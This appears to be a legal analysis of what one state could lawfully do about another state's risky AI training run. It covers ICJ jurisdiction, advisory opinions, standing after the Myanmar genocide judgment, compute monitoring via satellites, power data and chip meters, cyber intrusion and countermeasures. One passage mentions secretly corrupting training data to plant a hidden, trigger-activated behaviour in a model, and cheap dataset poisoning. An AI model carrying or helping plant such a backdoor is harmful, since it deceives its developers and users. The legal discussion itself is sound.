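In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war, Britain, France and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Britain wanted it to cover the compensation Albania owed from the *Corfu Channel* case. Italy claimed the gold because it had held a large stake in the bank, which Albania had nationalised without compensation. In *Monetary Gold removed from Rome in 1943* (1954), the International Court of Justice refused to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged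 Italy, and Albania had not consented to such a ruling.

State B's claim has the same structure, since State C is liable for helping with a breach only if State A has committed one. This would be true even if State A owed its duty to all states. In 1995 the Court accepted that the duty to respect self-determination was owed to all states, but it still refused to hear Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge Indonesia, which was not a party to the case.

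The rule does not protect State C from claims about its own conduct. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered jointly with Britain and New Zealand. The Court allowed the case because it could judge Australia without first judging the other two. If a State C company operated the cluster, State B could argue that State C had its own duty to supervise that company. If State B won, State C might have to restrain the company, but State A could still find another operator.

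### An advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state, including the one hosting the compute, can veto the request. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to request an opinion on nuclear weapons, although most of the nuclear powers objected.

In the *Eastern Carelia* case of 1923, the Court's predecessor declined to answer a question about a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia, which was not in the League of Nations, refused to take part. The present Court has never refused the General Assembly an opinion on this ground. Britain objected that a request about the Chagos Islands was a way of litigating its dispute with Mauritius without Britain's consent, but the Court answered in 2019 and found that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as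 rapidly as possible. Britain at first dismissed the opinion as non-binding, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

The Chagos opinion, though not binding, also affected Mauritius's case against the Maldives over their sea boundary. The Maldives invoked *Monetary Gold*, because Britain still claimed the islands and was not a party. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the argument, reasoning that the opinion had already settled who was sovereign. State B could try the same approach against State C, but only if an advisory opinion had dealt with State A's conduct in particular.

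A general question would have a better chance. The Assembly could ask the Court whether the duty to prevent significant harm applies to training an AI model before its release and, if so, what a host state must do. The Court is badly equipped to find out what State A's model can do, and this question would not require it to. A favourable answer would make it much harder for any host to claim that it had no duty to assess large runs. But the opinion would come too late for this run, since the climate opinion took 28 months from the request and the opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank took seven.

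### Suits by states that have suffered no injury

The Gambia is thousands of miles from Myanmar, and none of the victims were its citizens. But both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, and Article IX sends disputes to the Court. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees but had opted out of Article IX. The Court rejected this argument in 2022, holding that members owe the Convention's duties to one another (obligations *erga omnes partes*), so any member may sue over a breach. The American Society of International Law traces this reasoning to the Court's 1951 opinion on the Convention, in which it said that members have a common interest in preventing genocide and no individual interests.

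On 19 November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It also ordered Myanmar to repair the harm, for instance by letting the Rohingya return safely, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of an uninjured state, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026). Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken. The judgment is binding, but the Court cannot enforce it. The next step is the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, as Regan notes in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*.

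To use this route, State B needs a treaty that both states have joined, that covers the run, and that gives a court jurisdiction. State A has not joined any AI treaty, but it may have joined older treaties on other subjects.

| Treaty | What it might cover | Where an uninjured member can go |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Training a model to help destroy a group | The International Court of Justice, unless either state has opted out of Article IX |
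| 1966 Covenant on civil and political rights | Ignoring a foreseeable threat to life | The Human Rights Committee, if both states have accepted its procedure, but it cannot give a binding judgment |
| European Convention on Human Rights | The same | The European Court of Human Rights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Using the model to develop such weapons | The Security Council |

State B's best argument that a purely domestic run concerns everyone comes from the right to life, but the main global treaty on that right does not give the Court jurisdiction (second row). If both states belong to the Council of Europe, State B is much better off, because any member can bring a case against another without being a victim. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about Greece's military government in this way in 1967. But the Council has only 46 members, which do not include the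 United States or China.

State B might also rely on customary law instead of a treaty if both states have filed general declarations. It would then probably claim that State A's carelessness endangers State B's people. If State B could not show a special danger to itself, its standing would be uncertain, because The Gambia's right to sue came from being a party to a treaty.

How the Court handled evidence in November may matter more to State A than the rule on standing. Myanmar had kept UN investigators out. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that the Court responded by allowing itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", without formally lowering the standard of proof. The Court considered UN reports, witness evidence and satellite images together. If State A turned investigators away, a court might more readily infer that the state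 had never assessed the run. It would have much less reason to infer that the model was dangerous, since a government might also refuse access to protect trade secrets. The Court's approach could change, because the six dissenting judges accused the majority of being too flexible about evidence, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) points out that the Court's membership is changing.

### What outsiders can see

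States generally accept that satellites may photograph their territory without permission, but a drone flying over the data centre would need State A's consent. State B can also ask its chip companies for their sales records. The table compares these sources with what operators, special chips and inspectors could add.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | The building, cooling equipment, power lines and, with infrared cameras, heat | What the chips are doing |
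| Electricity data | Weeks of steady, heavy use | Whether the work is AI training |
| Chip sales records | Who bought the chips and how many | Resale, smuggling and chips from other suppliers |
| Operator's records | Customers, hours of chip use and network traffic | Other operators' sites |
| Meters built into chips | The number of operations | What the model can do |
| People on site | Outside connections, safety tests, logs and security | Hidden sites and copies of the model elsewhere |

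Electricity data can put an upper limit on the size of State A's training run. A site that draws 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, has about 100,000 chips. At peak speed, they could perform 7.7e26 operations in 90 days. The actual run uses 40% of that, but an outsider would not know this and could not rule out that the chips were serving customers instead of training a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that climate models and molecular simulations also use a lot of power, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training from power data alone.

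Software can identify AI training more accurately if the operator helps. Ansari describes classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use, network traffic and how hard the chips were working. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, which State A's company would have reason to do if its permit depended on the result.

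Meters inside the chips could measure the run directly. H100s already count operations and memory use, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. A stronger design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, but no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. State A's existing 100,000 chips would not have these meters. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He thinks the mechanisms should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic.

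Another proposed design would give each chip an allowance of operations that runs out unless someone renews it. State B could find this easier to defend legally than a hidden off switch. If State A's company had bought the chips on those terms, State B could order the designer to stop renewing the allowance, which looks more like refusing a sale than breaking into a foreign computer.

These sources are fairly good for finding a large site and narrowing estimates of its size. They provide little evidence about the facts that due diligence depends on, such as whether the model can reach the internet during training and whether State A's officials have looked at the safety tests. Outsiders can establish those facts only by entering the site or being given the records. Only the Security Council, which imposed inspections on Iraq, can require State A to allow this. The challenge inspections in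 MIRI's draft treaties would apply only to members.

### Ordering a company to hand over its records

If a State B company operates the data centre, State B could order the company to send it the logs. States increasingly compel the production of evidence held abroad by serving orders on companies within their reach, although the traditional view is that this requires the foreign state's consent.

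A warrant in an American drug investigation required Microsoft to disclose a customer's emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016. Ireland told the US Supreme Court that investigators should use the two countries' treaty on legal assistance. Congress ended the case in 2018 by passing a law that requires American providers to produce data they control, wherever they keep it.

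In *Investigative Jurisdiction*, Shurson (2025) argues that the law should accept such orders within limits. The investigating state must have jurisdiction over both the crime and the company, it may demand only digital evidence, and it must not violate another state's sovereignty or anyone's fundamental rights. State B could meet the first two conditions by making it a crime for its own companies to host unlicensed runs. The last would be harder to meet, because the records concern a local developer working in State A, which has a strong interest in protecting them. If the operator is also local to State A, State B has nobody to serve with an order.

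### Breaking into the network

State B's intelligence service might get into the cluster from abroad and read the logs without changing anything. Governments disagree about whether this would violate State A's sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups.

France and the African Union, which has 55 members, consider any unauthorised entry by a state into computer systems on another state's territory a violation of sovereignty, whatever the effects. According to EJIL: Talk!, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide written by a group of international experts, finds a violation only if the operation infringes the state's territorial integrity or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Physical damage or a loss of function can count as infringing territorial integrity. Most Western governments are close to this view. Britain doubts that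 a separate rule of sovereignty exists in cyberspace and relies on the rule against intervention, which covers only coercion. The United States has avoided taking a clear position.

| What State B does | France and the African Union | *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the logs | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Copies the weights | Violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
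| Secretly corrupts the training data | Violation | Disputed | Probably no violation |
| Disables the cluster to make State A abandon the run | Violation | Probably a violation | Possibly unlawful intervention |

Kurosaki thinks that AI training makes the second and third positions harder to maintain. Stealing a model's weights causes the victim no damage or loss of function, but it gives the thief the model's capability, which the owner cannot take back. Corrupted data can give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, perhaps months later. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have corrupted parts of some widely used training datasets for as little as $60. A test based on visible harm would protect the victim too late or not at all.

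Kurosaki also sees a conflict in the positions of Britain and the United States. Both have kept the legal threshold high, which leaves room for their own spying, but now describe compute or model weights as strategic assets. He expects this conflict to push customary law towards the French position.

Kurosaki is persuasive about the incentives, but the evidence that the law has changed is weak. An export control on model weights shows that a government values them, but not that it thinks foreign spies break international law by taking them. States constantly spy on one another, and Kurosaki responds by citing *Nicaragua* to argue that a rule remains intact when a state breaks it and denies doing so. But intelligence agencies deny their operations whether or not they think them lawful, so their denials do not show that a rule existed.

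State B may not know which position to prefer, because the British view would best suit it if it wants to look inside State A's cluster, but would also let State A look inside State B's chip companies. Even if breaking in were unlawful, State B might still be able to use what it found. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court condemned Britain's minesweeping but relied on the results.

### Countermeasures

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats. Refusing to sell chips normally counts as retorsion too. A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if State A had not broken the law first. For example, State B might suspend State A's rights under an aviation treaty, freeze its government's assets or interfere with the cluster. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the main conditions for countermeasures.

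- State A must actually have breached a duty to State B. If State B turns out to be wrong about this, it has broken the law itself.
- The aim must be to make State A comply, not to punish it, and the measures must end once it does.
- State B must normally ask State A to comply and offer to negotiate before it acts, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The effects should be reversible as far as possible.
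- The measures must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

State B would struggle to prove the first condition, a breach by State A, because most of the evidence is inside State A. Its strongest argument is probably that State A ignored credible warnings and refused to carry out any assessment, since State B can prove that from the correspondence. Without a breach, Kurosaki notes, State B is left with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) or a plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger.

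A state that responds to a real breach can still lose if its response is disproportionate. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The Court decided in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. In 1978 a tribunal considered the importance of the principle in dispute as well as the airlines' losses when it accepted an American plan to stop some Air France flights after France had blocked a Pan Am service to Paris.

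Before release, State B's only injury may be State A's refusal to assess the run or discuss it. Suspending some air routes until State A answers would be fairly easy to justify. Deleting the weights would be harder to justify, because the company could not recover months of work. Pausing the cluster for ten days falls between these, since it would waste about $48 million of computing at $2 per chip per hour, but the company could resume the run afterwards. State B might reply that its people's survival is at stake, so almost anything short of force is proportionate. Whether that is right depends on the same disputed probabilities as before, and State B would be judging its own case.

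### Countermeasures by uninjured states

If State A's run endangers the whole world, it may be unclear which states it has injured. The International Law Commission treats a breach of a disarmament treaty as an injury to all the other members, since each member disarms because the others do. A treaty capping AI training would probably work the same way, so any member could take countermeasures against a member that cheated. This reasoning does not cover State A, which never joined.

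The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures over breaches of other duties owed to all, because it found too little state practice. There is more now. In 2022, governments that Russia had not attacked helped to freeze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. But they seldom called this a countermeasure, so it is weak evidence of what they think the law allows. Estonia said in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim of cyber operations, while France said the same year that they may not.

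The November judgment gives Estonia's side some encouragement. When the Commission wrote in 2001 that an uninjured state could demand reparation for the victims, it admitted that this partly went beyond existing law. EJIL: Talk! describes the practice since then as scarce to non-existent, but the Court applied the rule anyway. It might do the same for countermeasures. But in The Gambia's case, judges decided that Myanmar had broken the law before anyone had to make reparation, while a state taking countermeasures decides this for itself. Also, if 40 governments each take a measure that is proportionate on its own, the combined effect on State A could be ruinous, and there is no agreed rule for adding them up.

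### Rulings and practice that would settle these points

An advisory opinion on unreleased models would do the most to clarify State A's duties. A case between two states with general declarations could settle whether an uninjured state may sue over a customary duty, unless the Court dismissed the case on a narrower ground, as it did when the Marshall Islands sued.

The dispute over remote access is more likely to depend on what governments say after a major theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American or British model, and the American or British government called the entry itself a violation of sovereignty, the French position would gain the support it most needs. If that government responded only with sanctions and indictments, the law would change little. It would also be informative if the accused government admitted the operation and defended it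 as lawful, though governments rarely do.

To test whether uninjured states may lawfully take countermeasures, one of them would have to break an obligation openly, cite a breach of a duty owed to all as its reason, and see how others reacted. Wide acceptance, including from states that are often the targets of sanctions, would be strong evidence that such countermeasures are lawful. Russia or another target could also bring the question to a court, if it found one with jurisdiction.
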